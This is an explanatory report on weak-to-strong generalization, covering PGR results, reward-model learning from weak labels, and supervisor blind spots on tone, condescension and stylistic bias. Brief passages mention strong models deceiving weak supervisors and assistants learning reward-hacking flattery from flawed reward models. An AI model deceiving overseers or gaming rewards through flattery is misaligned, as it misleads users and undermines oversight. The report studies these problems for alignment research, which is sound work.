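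Students trained on all eight datasets together did about as well, on average, as separate students trained on one dataset each. Performance on the other skills hardly changed when the researchers replaced the labels for one skill with labels from a smaller supervisor, or when they removed a skill from the training data. Weak labels on one task therefore seem to harm mainly performance on that task, at least among tasks as distinct as these.

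Smaller models gained more over their supervisors. But the supervisors also grew at each step, and better supervisors leave less room for improvement, so this pattern doesn't show that PGR falls as students grow. The students also missed some questions that their supervisors had answered correctly, which an average improvement can hide.

### Tasks that take many steps

In *agent tasks*, a model takes a series of actions and sees the result of each before choosing the next. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used simulated environments for shopping (WebShop), science experiments (ScienceWorld) and household chores (AlfWorld). The supervisor was Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and the student was the 13-billion version.

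The supervisor attempted each task several times. The researchers merged attempts that began with the same actions into a tree, so that a success and a failure might share a path up to the action where they diverged. They then searched the tree for the most successful path and trained the student to imitate it. The ceiling model learned to prefer expert demonstrations to a strong model's own attempts. The average rewards, multiplied by 100, give these PGRs:

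| | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 47.1 | 56.9 | 58.3 | 88% |
| ScienceWorld | 41.2 | 58.2 | 56.9 | 108% |
| AlfWorld | 44.8 | 57.5 | 59.0 | 89% |

These are among the highest figures for any task, but the supervision did not come from the weak model alone. The environment reliably scored each of the supervisor's attempts, and the researchers used those scores to find the best path for the student to imitate. The main comparison does not include a student trained on the supervisor's attempts without scores, so it is unclear how much of the recovery came from the weak model and how much from the environment.

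The student's PGR also depends on the choice of ceiling. A strong model trained only to imitate the experts scored 51.0 on WebShop, and using it as the ceiling would raise the student's PGR from 88% to 251%.

### Results by task

The ratios below use different ceilings and measures, so small differences between rows mean little. In the mathematics row, the students trained on all the supervisor's solutions. The trend in that row shows the effect of using larger students with the same 1.5-billion-parameter supervisor, averaged over five tests.

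| Task and source | Format | Gap between models | PGR | Trend as the student grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets, Burns and colleagues | Yes or no | Up to seven orders of magnitude in compute | About 25% at the widest gap, often above 50% for the largest students | Rises |
| 21 language datasets, EleutherAI | Yes or no | 0.5 to 8 billion parameters | Positive on all 21 | One student size |
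| Chess puzzles, Burns and colleagues | Written move | Many orders of magnitude in compute | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, above 40% for some small gaps | Falls |
| ImageNet, Burns and colleagues | Choice of category | AlexNet to two DINO models | 58% and 41% | Lower for the larger of two students |
| MATH500, Yuan and colleagues | Written solution | 0.5 or 1.5 to 7 billion parameters | 41% and 58% | Roughly flat from 14 to 32 billion (47% and 50%) |
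| Eight abilities, Zhou and colleagues | Mixed | One model size to the next | Students beat supervisors on average | Unclear, because supervisors grew too |
| Agent tasks, Ye and colleagues | Series of actions | 7 to 13 billion parameters | 88–108%, using the environment's scores | One student size in the main comparison |

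## Recovery on human preferences

Burns and colleagues found much lower recovery on human preferences than in language classification. Naive finetuning usually closed about a tenth of the performance gap between the weak supervisor and the strong model's ceiling. Because developers use preference data to train the reward models that they then use to train their assistants, this low recovery is the least encouraging of the 2023 results for safety.

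### The ChatGPT reward-model experiment

The data was a private mixture of several datasets that OpenAI had used to train ChatGPT's reward models. Each example contained a conversation ending with a user message, and at least two possible replies, which could come from people or stronger models. Labellers had compared the replies in pairs and picked the better one in each pair.

Both models scored replies with the single-output head described earlier. Classification heads started from the weights for the tokens "0" and "1", but no token means "good reply", so Burns and colleagues took the starting weights for this head from an arbitrary token.

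PGR was usually about 10% and almost never exceeded 20%, even when supervisor and student were fairly close in compute. Larger students had higher PGR in classification, but for reward models it stayed low across the range of model sizes. Training a series of models of intermediate size, which had worked well in chess, brought no improvement. The paper's main comparison for reward models uses a GPT-2-level supervisor and a student at about the level of GPT-3.5, which is a narrower range than for classification and chess, where the students were GPT-4.

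Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary RLHF will probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work. They listed the difference between classification and reward modelling as an open question. A November 2025 forum post titled *Weak-To-Strong Generalization* argues that the poor result on reward modelling limits the method's usefulness in any alignment scheme that uses reward modelling. One of the original authors told the post's writer that they had not been working on the method because it sometimes fails.

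### Later experiments on open data

Some later results look much better. Le and colleagues trained reward models on six public datasets, three about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. They used Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen models with 1.7 and 8 billion. The table gives the accuracy of the supervisor, student and ceiling, in that order, for naive finetuning when the training and test pairs came from the same dataset.

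| Dataset | Basis of the labels | Llama (%) | Qwen (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | Graded preferences from several annotators | 74.0, 75.7, 79.3 | 75.7, 72.7, 79.2 |
| Anthropic Helpful | Human choices between two replies | 69.5, 72.6, 72.6 | 71.1, 71.5, 71.3 |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4's ratings on several criteria | 74.9, 76.7, 77.3 | 77.0, 76.6, 77.4 |
| Anthropic Harmless | Human choices between two replies | 70.0, 73.1, 72.5 | 71.8, 73.3, 72.7 |
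| PKU-SafeRLHF | Which reply is safer | 85.9, 90.8, 89.3 | 88.0, 88.8, 88.1 |
| RAIL | Several responsible-AI criteria | 89.2, 90.2, 91.1 | 89.3, 88.8, 92.0 |

On average, the students scored only 1 point below their ceilings, and five of the twelve beat them. But the supervisors were only 2.2 points below the ceilings, so there was little to recover. The averages also differed between the model families. Llama students gained 2.6 points out of an average gap of 3.1, while Qwen students did slightly worse than their supervisors.

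HelpSteer3 had the widest gap between supervisor and ceiling in both families, but the Llama student recovered only 32% of it and the Qwen student fell 3 points below its supervisor. Even the Llama gap of 5.3 points is hard to measure precisely on 915 test pairs. If the supervisor and ceiling disagree on a fifth of the pairs, the gap is less than four standard errors.

These experiments differ from the 2023 one in several ways. The students had five to eight times as many parameters as their supervisors, while the GPT-4 family used in 2023 spanned a factor of ten million in compute. Most of the models in these experiments were also instruction-tuned, so they had probably already learned something about what people like in a reply. The 2023 ChatGPT students were base models, which had only been pretrained. The datasets differ too, and nobody outside OpenAI can rerun the 2023 experiment on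 its original data.

Wen and colleagues came closer to the 2023 conditions. They used a base model as the student, chose a supervisor that left a substantial gap, and trained on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. They tuned established methods by hand for a week and reached a best PGR of 0.23 on a test that included unfamiliar kinds of data, which is close to the upper end of the ChatGPT results. However, most of their baselines also recovered only about 0.2 across a set of tasks that included checking mathematical solutions and code, which do have right answers. They had deliberately made all of these tasks hard, and the large advantage of classification over preferences did not reappear.

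The 2023 finding therefore still holds for base models and wide gaps between supervisor and student. It does not show that students always learn preferences badly from weak labels, or that preferences are harder to learn than every task with known correct answers.

### Why recovery might be lower

**Noisy human labels.** People disagree about replies and make mistakes, so label noise could explain the low PGR. The noise could be in the test set, the ceiling's training data or the supervisor's training data. Random errors in the test labels cancel out of PGR, as shown earlier. Random errors in the ceiling's training data would, if anything, lower the ceiling and raise PGR.

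The remaining possible explanation is the supervisor, whose labels may be worse because its training data is noisy. But if the extra errors are random, the student should be able to average them out. In the synthetic experiment described earlier, Burns and colleagues flipped labels at random, and the student still became much more accurate than the labels. Random noise alone therefore can't explain a PGR of 10%.

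Results on the open datasets also suggest that noise is not the main obstacle. Llama's ceiling agreed with the labels on only 73% of pairs in Anthropic Helpful, yet the student closed almost the whole gap. On RAIL, where the ceiling reached 91% and noise should therefore have been less of a problem, the student closed just over half the gap.

Noise that falls mainly on close pairs could distort PGR more. In the earlier example, supervisor, student and ceiling have true accuracies of 60%, 68% and 76%. Suppose the student's 8-point gain comes entirely from close pairs, where 40% of the test labels are wrong. Its measured gain would be only 1.6 points. If the ceiling makes the same gain plus another 8 points on clear pairs, its measured lead over the supervisor is 9.6 points, and PGR is 0.17 instead of 0.5. Nobody has shown that the ChatGPT student's gains were distributed this way.

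In classification, the weak labels only have to point to a concept such as truth or sentiment, which appears often in a large model's pretraining data. A reward model has to learn a less familiar concept, which reply OpenAI's labellers would choose. That depends partly on the labellers' instructions and habits. The ceiling model can learn these from the labellers' choices, but the student has to infer them from the weak model's poor imitation of those choices.

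This explanation has the most direct support. The extra round of text prediction described earlier raised students' PGR by 10–20 percentage points. Also stopping training at the ideal moment brought PGR to 30–40%, which is comparable to the other tasks. However, some of the replies in that round came from people or stronger models, so it may have taught the student what good replies look like rather than drawing out something the student already represented.

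Wen and colleagues tried one of their methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production data. The method corrects weak labels using the base model's own preferences between replies. Accuracy rose by only half a point, which was within the noise, because those preferences were too weak to correct much. The researchers suspect that they elicited the preferences poorly, since they only asked the model for a one-token choice between A and B. Letting it reason before choosing might have worked better.

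A labeller may consider accuracy, tone, safety and length, but records only which reply they preferred. The student then has to learn how to recognise each criterion and how much weight to give it, and a weak supervisor can get that weighting wrong.

For example, suppose labellers always prefer the more accurate reply, even when the other is kinder. The supervisor recognises kindness easily but often misses factual errors, so when the two criteria conflict, it picks the kinder reply 60% of the time. If a student that can recognise both qualities perfectly learns to pick the kinder reply in these conflicts, it will be wrong every time and do worse than its supervisor. Averaging out the supervisor's mistakes would have helped if there were only one criterion, but here it leads the student to the supervisor's most frequent choice, which is wrong.

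The results from Le and colleagues offer weak support. Harmlessness is arguably a narrower standard than helpfulness, and students recovered more of it in both model families. Llama students gained 3.0 points on harmlessness, where the average gap was 2.6, and 2.2 points on helpfulness, where the average gap was 3.6. Qwen students gained 0.6 points on harmlessness and lost 1.0 on helpfulness. Among the harmlessness datasets, recovery was worst on RAIL, which combines several criteria. But the differences are small, and the six datasets also differ in other ways.

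A proper test would keep the models and replies the same and change only the number of criteria behind the labels. *Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024), a study of whether strong models deceive weak supervisors, partly does this by comparing students that learned only to be harmless with students that also had a conflicting goal. However, a goal chosen to conflict with harmlessness poorly represents the mixed standards of ordinary labellers.

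Unlike the classification students, the reward-model students trained without early stopping, but this can account for only a small part of the difference in recovery. When Burns and colleagues used reference labels to find the best stopping point for the reward models, performance gap recovered (PGR) rose by only about 5 percentage points. The chess students also trained without early stopping, yet they recovered much more when the gap between supervisor and student was small. The arbitrary starting weights of the output head may also have mattered, but the paper doesn't compare them with any alternative.

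PGR becomes erratic when the supervisor and the ceiling perform almost equally well. In the experiments by Le and colleagues, it ranged from −89% to over 1,000% for naive finetuning. A small gap would therefore scatter results on both sides of the true value. The ChatGPT results were consistently low across many pairs of models, so a small gap explains them poorly. It is a much better explanation for why the open-data results look so good.

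### Values or understanding?

Burns and colleagues count it as a failure when the student copies its supervisor's preferences. This may seem backwards if the supervisor represents humanity, because people might be glad if a very capable system adopted their preferences as they are instead of treating them as a flawed approximation of some other set.

The goal makes more sense if the overseers know what they want but have to guess which option achieves it, as with the million lines of code mentioned earlier. The ideal student would then pursue the same aim and correct the overseers' wrong guesses.

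It isn't clear that the ChatGPT experiment tests this. A small language model might lack the values, the understanding of the task, or both. Suppose a user has missed a dose of medicine and asks whether to take a double dose. One reply warmly says yes, and the other bluntly warns that this could be dangerous. The human labeller chooses the warning, and the small supervisor chooses the warm reply. The weak label would be the same whether the supervisor didn't represent the danger at all or represented it but gave more weight to warmth.

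PGR rises equally whichever mistake the student corrects. The difference between the mistakes would be crucial with human overseers, who would want a model to correct their misunderstanding of the medicine. But a model that replaced their priorities with its own would be a safety problem in itself.

An experiment could separate the two by using a pair of equally accurate supervisors. One would learn from the right preferences but be too small to understand difficult replies. The other would be able to understand them but would learn from labels that rank warmth above safety. If students outperformed both supervisors by the same amount, high recovery would be weak evidence that a student respects its overseers' values.

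Overseers who know they are guessing would be unwise to train a model on their guesses. They could instead train it to follow instructions on tasks they can check, then tell it to do a good job and not hurt anyone. Any method based on weak preference labels should at least outperform this alternative.

The best reply is that weak-to-strong training doesn't have to convey the whole of human values. Burns and colleagues propose narrower targets, such as whether a statement is true, whether an action endangers people, whether a response follows the user's instructions, and whether code contains a security flaw. They explicitly assume that developers can make a superhuman research model safe enough to avoid catastrophe without first settling hard philosophical questions about values. *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, a post about how the method fits into wider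 alignment plans, gives the example of training a model to tell the truth on questions that people can answer, in the hope that it would also do so on questions they can't.

This reply answers much of the objection. Whether code has a security flaw depends far less on anyone's values than which of two responses is nicer does, and overseers wouldn't have to label anything they didn't understand. The plain-language alternative depends on similar generalisation, because the model has to extend its idea of "don't hurt anyone" from cases people can check to cases they can't. But the reply works better for the wider research programme than for the ChatGPT experiment, whose labels reflect overall preference rather than one of these narrower targets.

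### From preference pairs to a trained assistant

Developers care more about how an assistant behaves after training on a reward model's scores than about the reward model's accuracy on pairs of responses. Burns and colleagues left it to future work to test whether a reward model trained on weak labels would hold up under reinforcement learning.

Two reward models with the same accuracy, say 70% of pairs, can produce very different assistants. Suppose the first makes its mistakes on pairs that are nearly equal in quality. An assistant trained on its scores would lose little. Suppose the second makes its mistakes by scoring replies that flatter the user too high. Reinforcement learning would push an assistant towards flattery, which reliably raises the score, and the assistant could soon flatter users more extremely than any reply in the test set.

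Le and colleagues ran a small test of this kind. Their Llama reward models scored four replies to each UltraFeedback prompt, and the researchers checked how often the top-scoring reply was the best one, which would happen 25% of the time by chance. Two students trained with the confidence loss, one on HelpSteer3 and the other on Anthropic Helpful, both had a pairwise accuracy of 70.5%, but the first picked the best reply 47.1% of the time and the second 44.2%. Choosing among four existing replies is a much easier test than reinforcement learning, which can generate new replies that exploit a reward model's mistakes.

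Some researchers skip the strong reward model and use weak preferences to train the assistant directly. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* uses a weak reward model to score two replies, then trains the strong model with the higher-scoring one as "chosen" and the other as "rejected". These are in effect hard labels, so a small difference in score counts as much as a large one. *Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (Tao and Li, 2025) studies feedback from a weak language model as a compromise between human labelling, which is expensive, and a top-tier model, which needs more computing power. For that purpose, the feedback can be useful even if PGR is low, as long as the resulting assistant is good enough.

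We therefore can't predict how good an assistant will be from a PGR of 10% on preference pairs. If most of the unrecovered gap comes from pairs where the two responses are almost equally good, the assistant may be almost as good as one trained on human labels. If it comes from consistent errors about safety or honesty, the assistant could be much worse than we would expect from the accuracy figures.

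## Why weak supervisors mislabel tone, subtle bias and other close calls

A weak supervisor may pick the worse reply because the two are almost equally good, or because it misses what makes one of them worse. Mistakes on near-ties are scattered, and each matters little. But a supervisor that can't detect a particular cue makes the same mistake whenever that cue appears, even on pairs that people find easy. Judgements about tone and prejudice are prone to both problems.

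### What makes a preference subtle

A preference is subtle when the margin is small or when the deciding cue only makes sense in context, and often both are true. In the earlier example about bread, one reply added that most people work the problem out on their first attempt. The remark is condescending because the reader has just failed, even though none of its words is rude.

*Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (Kang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of such remarks built from the Chinese television drama *Empresses in the Palace*. In one scene, a consort warmly congratulates a rival on conceiving within days. Everyone present knows that the Emperor has hardly visited the rival, so the compliment hints that he may not be the father. The Empress catches the insult, but a less astute consort takes the remark as sincere praise.

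People often hide an insult on purpose. *CEI* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models work out what speakers mean, draws on Brown and Levinson's theory that people speak more indirectly when the potential offence is greater and the power gap is wider. It also draws on Pinker and colleagues' argument that indirect speech lets a speaker deny the meaning later. If the speaker can plausibly deny a slight, the wording alone doesn't prove it, so a model that relies on wording will tend to miss it.

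"Subtle bias" can refer to the reply or to the supervisor. If a reply compares two equally qualified job candidates and calls the man brilliant and the woman hard-working, the reply is prejudiced and the supervisor has to detect it. A supervisor that prefers long replies, whatever they are about, is itself biased. The two kinds of bias can combine, so a supervisor that favours polished prose may choose the prejudiced comparison because it is better written.

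### Random errors on close pairs

A simple model shows how quickly labels get worse as the margin shrinks. Suppose the supervisor's score for each reply equals the reply's true quality plus a random error, drawn independently from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The difference between two scores then has an error with a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. If the margin is *m*, the supervisor puts the pair in the wrong order with probability

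P(wrong order) = Φ(−m / √2),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. For a margin of 2 this is about 8%, and for a margin of 0.2 it is about 44%.

Human labellers are also unreliable on close pairs. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a labeller picks the worse reply with probability 1 / (1 + e^m), where m is the margin between the two replies. This probability is 12% for a margin of 2 and 45% for a margin of 0.2. If the supervisor and the labeller err independently, their errors combine as follows.

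| | Margin of 2 | Margin of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor picks the worse reply | 8% | 44% |
| Human labeller picks the worse reply | 12% | 45% |
| Supervisor agrees with the human label | 82% | 51% |
| A perfect judge agrees with the human label | 88% | 55% |

Most of the room for improvement is on close pairs, but very little of it shows up when accuracy is measured against the test labels. A perfect judge would get 44 more of every 100 close pairs right than the supervisor does, but its measured accuracy would be only about 4 points higher. On clear pairs, a perfect judge would be 8 points more accurate than the supervisor, and its measured accuracy would be 6 points higher.

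Halving the errors in a weak supervisor's scores reduces wrong labels on the close pairs only from 44% to 39%. Reducing wrong labels to 8% would require cutting the errors to a tenth of their original size.

More data helps a lot with close calls, as long as the supervisor's errors are random. Suppose replies that give the answer before the explanation are slightly better, and the supervisor prefers them in about 56% of pairs. Over 101 such pairs, the majority of labels is right about 87% of the time, and over 1,001 pairs it is almost always right. A student that recognises what these pairs have in common can therefore learn the preference from very poor labels. The extra labels have to come from different pairs, because a trained reward model gives the same reply the same score every time.

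### When the supervisor misses the cue

More data of the same kind doesn't help if the supervisor can't detect the feature that matters. Suppose polite wording adds 2 to a reply's quality and condescension subtracts 2.2. The supervisor detects polite wording but not condescension, and its scores have the same random errors as before.

| Pair | Better reply | True margin | Difference the supervisor detects | Wrong labels |
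|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite or plain, neither condescending | Polite | 2 | 2, in the right direction | 8% |
| Both polite, one condescending | Respectful | 2.2 | None | 50% |
| Polite but condescending, or plain and respectful | Plain | 0.2 | 2, in the wrong direction | 92% |

When both replies are polite, the supervisor can only guess, even though the margin is large. A supervisor that detected both politeness and condescension would label 94% of these pairs correctly. When polite wording hides the condescension, the supervisor gets 92% of the labels wrong. Random error alone would produce 44% wrong labels, because the margin is only 0.2, and missing the condescension causes the increase. Adding more of these pairs makes it more certain that most labels will favour the condescending reply.

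The supervisor's overall accuracy can hide this. If 80 of every 100 pairs are of the ordinary type in the top row and 10 are of each other type, the supervisor gets about 79% right overall, even though it fails on nearly every hidden slight. Soft labels don't reveal the problem either. A detected difference of 2 becomes a probability of 88%, so the supervisor is typically as confident when politeness leads it to the wrong label as when it leads to the right one.

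If a supervisor's accuracy on a group of pairs is clearly below 50%, some of its errors are systematic, because random error alone can only reduce accuracy to the level of guessing. This does not show whether a student trained on the supervisor's labels will learn the same mistake.

### How well models detect hidden slights

One task in Kang and colleagues' test measures this blind spot directly by having the model classify a line of dialogue as genuinely polite, mock-polite or openly impolite. The open model Qwen3-8B scored 32.1%, about the same as random guessing, and the larger Qwen3-32B scored 48.1%. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.7 Flash both scored 89.6%, so the strongest current models can usually make a distinction that a small model misses.

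The small model's failure doesn't seem to come only from a lack of information. When Kang and colleagues added the full scene to the prompt, the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 became 3.7 points more accurate across the multiple-choice tasks, but Qwen3-8B became 3.3 points less accurate. Adding a textbook definition of mock politeness made both models worse. A short excerpt from an expert's commentary on the scene raised Gemma's accuracy from 65.7% to 85.2%, though the commentary came close to giving the answer.

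A trained supervisor would probably score higher than this, because Qwen3-8B had no training on the task. After training on 338 worked interpretations from the commentary, along with reinforcement learning, the same model classified 67.9% of the lines correctly. But many weak supervisors have far fewer than 8 billion parameters, and ordinary preference labels don't include an explanation of why a remark is insulting.

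Jang and Frassinelli (2024), in *Generalizable Sarcasm Detection Is Just Around The Corner, Of Course!*, finetuned models on four sarcasm datasets and tested each model on all four. Most did poorly on the other datasets, which differed in setting and in how aggressive the sarcasm was. Within a dataset, models learned better from third parties' labels than from labels supplied by the people who wrote the remarks, perhaps because third parties, like the model, see only the text. Labellers who compare an assistant's replies are usually third parties too, so their labels may miss slights that the user would have felt.

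### Style against substance

*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) shows how strongly surface features can affect a judge model's preferences. For each feature, such as bold text, the researchers made 200 pairs of replies that were identical except that one had the feature removed. An unbiased judge would prefer each version about half the time. GPT-4 Turbo preferred bold text in 89.5% of pairs and an affirmative tone in 88.75%. ArmoRM, an open reward model, preferred bold text in 98% of pairs but an affirmative tone in only 28.5%, so supervisors can have opposite biases about tone.

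Very little data can create such a bias. The researchers removed every example containing a list from a preference dataset and trained a reward model on the rest. The model scored the reply with a list higher in 51% of the test pairs. When they added pairs in which the reply with a list always won, making up 0.7% of the data, the figure rose to 77.5%. A supervisor could similarly acquire a bias from a handful of labellers.

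*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether reward models favour correctness over style. Most earlier benchmarks compared a strong model's reply with a weak model's, so a reward model could do well by recognising the strong model's style. In most of *RM-Bench*, GPT-4o wrote both replies, one of which contained a subtle error. In one example, the correct reply says that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and the wrong one says entanglement. A reward model gave the correct reply 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47, but it gave a longer version of the wrong reply 4.66.

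Each reply came in three styles (short, detailed, and detailed with formatting), so the researchers could compare any style of correct reply with any style of wrong reply. They tested nearly 40 reward models from 2024, which newer ones have since replaced. The table shows the accuracy of the model with the best average and of a much larger model.

| Style of the two replies | Skywork-Reward (8 billion parameters) | Nemotron-Reward (340 billion) |
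|---|---|---|
| Correct reply is more detailed or formatted | 89.0% | 81.0% |
| Both have the same style | 74.7% | 71.4% |
| Wrong reply is more detailed or formatted | 46.6% | 56.1% |

If extra detail and formatting raise a reply's score about as much as being correct does, the margin model predicts accuracies of 91%, 75% and 50%, which are close to Skywork's figures. The problem was worse on mathematics and code, where Skywork's accuracy was only 28.4% and 30.7% when the wrong reply had the more elaborate style. Both figures are well below chance, so style was pushing its choices towards the wrong reply.

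The bias isn't always towards longer replies. One of the twenty best models, a version of SOLAR, was right 69.4% of the time when the wrong reply was more elaborate, but only 57.5% of the time when the correct reply was more elaborate. Difficulty also varied by subject. Skywork averaged 95.7% on safety questions, where the better reply often refuses a harmful request and the worse one complies. That difference is much more obvious than one wrong word in an explanation.

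*RM-Bench* is good evidence that surface features can outweigh a small but important difference in content. It is weaker evidence about tone, because Liu and colleagues tested whether reward models could detect factual errors, faulty reasoning and unsafe content, but not condescension or prejudice.

### Changing the tone of a reply

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) tested how changing the tone of replies in real preference data affected a small open reward model. The model had 435 million parameters and was trained on Anthropic's data about helpful and harmless replies. It agreed with the human choice on 74% of pairs. After a language model rewrote a random 1% of the pairs in a different tone while keeping the meaning, agreement fell to 71%.

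They then looked for the changes that made the reward model switch from the human choice to the other reply, using only texts that GPT-4 had rated the same for helpfulness and harmlessness before and after the rewrite. Of the features they examined, only positive tone had a statistically significant effect. The odds of a switch rose by a factor of 1.13 when the chosen reply became less positive, and by a factor of 1.12 when the rejected reply became more positive.

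These effects are small. If the chance of a switch were 10%, multiplying the odds by 1.13 would raise it to about 11%. The result supports the idea that a cheerful tone can make up for a worse reply, but it doesn't suggest that tone dominates the scores. The rewriting model may also have changed the meaning in ways the checks missed.

The same study suggests that close pairs are common in real preference data. GPT-4 found no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness between the two replies in 73% of the pairs. Where it did find one, it agreed with the human label on 86% of the pairs the reward model had ordered correctly both before and after training on this data. On pairs the reward model had ordered wrongly both times, GPT-4 agreed only 34% of the time. The human labels for those pairs may have been mistaken, or GPT-4 and the reward model may have missed the same thing, and comparing models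 with each other can't settle which.

### Why some reward models depend more on wording

How a reward model computes its score affects how much that score depends on a reply's exact wording. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares two designs. An explicit reward model adds an output head that turns the language model's internal representation of a reply into a score, as in the experiments by Burns and colleagues. An implicit reward model has no added head and bases its score on how much more probable the reply is under the trained model than under a reference model, which is usually the same model before training.

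The researchers trained explicit and implicit models from six small language models on the same data. When they paraphrased or translated the test replies, the explicit models were more accurate in most comparisons. On unfamiliar subjects, such as mathematics and code, the implicit models did as well or better.

Implicit and explicit reward models learn different things from the same example. Training an implicit model to score a reply highly makes that reply's exact words more probable. This may not raise the score of a reply that says the same thing in other words, and can even lower it. An explicit model learns through its internal representation, which is often similar for replies with similar meanings. An implicit and an explicit supervisor of the same size, trained on the same data, can therefore make different mistakes about tone. Skywork-Reward has an explicit head and still makes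 such mistakes.

### Matching the tone to the request

The right tone also depends on who is asking. A lawyer who wants a definition of armed robbery needs precise, formal language, while a speaker preparing a safety workshop for teenagers needs something more relaxed. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested whether reward models adjust to such differences. Language models wrote four replies to each of 1,097 requests, varying features such as formality, technical detail and length. For each reply, a language model then wrote a more specific request that only that reply suited.

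The main test, Best-of-N accuracy, measured how often a model picked the most suitable of the four replies. Guessing would score 25%. The best of 24 reward models, Qwen3-235B, scored 49.27%. It is a general-purpose model with 235 billion parameters that was prompted to rank the replies. A trained reward model with 8 billion parameters scored almost the same, 49.16%. In direct comparisons between two replies, both models were right about 70% of the time.

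The larger model's rankings were also less stable. When Zhou and Li reworded the request without changing its meaning, that model ranked the four replies in the same order across all three versions only 16% of the time, compared with 58% for the smaller one. A larger supervisor may therefore not be enough to fix mistakes about tone.

The task in *RMGAP* is in some ways easier than judging hidden slights, because the request indicates which style the user wants. But language models wrote all the requests and replies, and some of the differences may be too fine for people to care about. Asking people to choose between the same replies would show how much of the remaining error matters.

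### When people disagree

Under the margin model, every pair has a better reply, and labellers sometimes miss it. But on many close calls, people want different things. Suppose half of labellers strongly prefer concise replies and the other half strongly prefer detailed ones, each with a margin of 2. Each labeller picks their preferred style 88% of the time, but together their choices split evenly. The Bradley–Terry formula would give the two replies equal scores, although almost nobody thinks they are equally good.

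In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found many such pairs in two datasets where several people had judged each pair. They counted a pair as divergent if labellers disagreed about which reply was better, but excluded pairs where everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs were divergent, compared with 24% in HelpSteer2. Some labellers significantly preferred one reply while others significantly preferred the other in 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

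The researchers then examined a sample of divergent pairs by hand to find the reasons for disagreement, and a pair could have more than one. Length was a factor in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, and unclear requests were a factor in about a fifth of each. Errors in the replies, which some labellers might have missed, were a factor in only 14% and 24% respectively. Most of the disagreement therefore came from taste or different readings of the request rather than from carelessness.

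Reward models don't represent this disagreement well. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry models on the same datasets and checked whether small differences in score identified the pairs on which people strongly disagreed. The score differences did slightly worse than chance, and the models were often as decisive on these pairs as on pairs where labellers agreed. A supervisor like this would give the student confident soft labels on questions that divide people.

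Models that predicted a range of scores for each reply were better at finding the divisive pairs, but still far from reliable. On HelpSteer2, the best of them scored 0.65, compared with 0.48 for the standard model, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Some of a weak supervisor's apparent mistakes about tone are therefore only differences of taste. A supervisor that picks the brisker of two replies may disagree with the majority without having missed anything. The standard public release of HelpSteer2 leaves out pairs with high disagreement, so experiments that use it avoid much of this problem but test models on fewer close calls than real users would present.

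### Learning from clear cases

If labels on close pairs are unreliable, developers could train only on clear pairs and hope that the model extends what it learns to close ones. *Easy-to-hard generalisation* means doing well on hard examples after training only on easy ones. It differs from weak-to-strong generalisation in that the training labels are correct but cover only part of the task.

Burns and colleagues tested this on chess puzzles, which are rated by how well people solve them. They trained models on correct answers to easy puzzles, setting the maximum rating between 800 and 1300, and counted puzzles rated 2000 or more as hard. Finetuning improved the models' average performance across all the test puzzles, and the improvement often extended to puzzles rated 1500 or higher. On the hard puzzles, the models did about as well as before or slightly worse.

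Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, were more encouraging. They used questions about science, mathematics and general knowledge, and compared models that had learned from easy questions with models that had learned from hard ones. Their measure resembles PGR, but its lower end is the same model without any training examples:

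supervision gap recovered = (easy − untrained) / (hard − untrained),

where each term is accuracy on hard questions. Easy training usually recovered 70–100% of the gap. It could even beat hard training when the hard questions had more labelling errors, or cost so much to label that developers could afford fewer of them. Preference data might present the same trade-off, since labels are much noisier on close pairs. Hase and colleagues also saw signs that recovery may fall when the gap in difficulty is very wide.

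Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, found a much clearer fall in the benefit of training as the gap in difficulty between training and test questions widened. They estimated how hard each question was from the past results of thousands of models, and sorted the questions from six benchmarks into ten levels of difficulty. They then trained models on one level at a time and tested them on the others. Training helped most on neighbouring levels, and when the gap was wide, models sometimes did worse than with no training at all.

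The two studies may disagree because they measured difficulty differently. Hase and colleagues mostly used human measures, such as school grade, while Kordi and colleagues found that such measures usually have little to do with how hard a question is for a model. Questions that are hard for people may include many that are easy for a model, which would make generalisation look better than it is. In oversight, people would choose training examples they can judge confidently, so human difficulty is the relevant measure, but it may not predict where the model fails.

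Neither study used preferences. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) comes closer, because it trains a model to evaluate answers on easy tasks and then uses that evaluator to supervise another model on hard tasks. It argues that evaluators can generalise to hard tasks even when models trained to produce answers don't. Reward models are also evaluators, so there is some reason to hope that they will generalise too.

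For tone, much would depend on how developers chose the clear cases. If, in the two-feature example, they kept only pairs where the supervisor detected a difference in wording, they would remove the pairs on which it guesses but keep every pair in which a polite response contains a slight. If people chose the clear cases instead, the labels would be right, but the student might never learn from them that condescension matters. The training set would need some blatant condescension in polite language so that the student could learn to recognise milder examples.

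### Measuring recovery on tone

Mistakes about tone, politeness and subtle prejudice may help explain the low recovery on preferences, but this is an inference, because no study appears to have reported PGR separately for them. Evidence that small models miss hidden slights and that reward models overvalue style makes it plausible. But nobody outside OpenAI knows how many of the ChatGPT pairs depended on tone, and direct tests of tone found effects of very different sizes. In *From Lists to Emojis*, an affirmative tone swayed some judges strongly, though not all in the same direction. In *SEAL*, differences in how positive the tone was had only a small effect.

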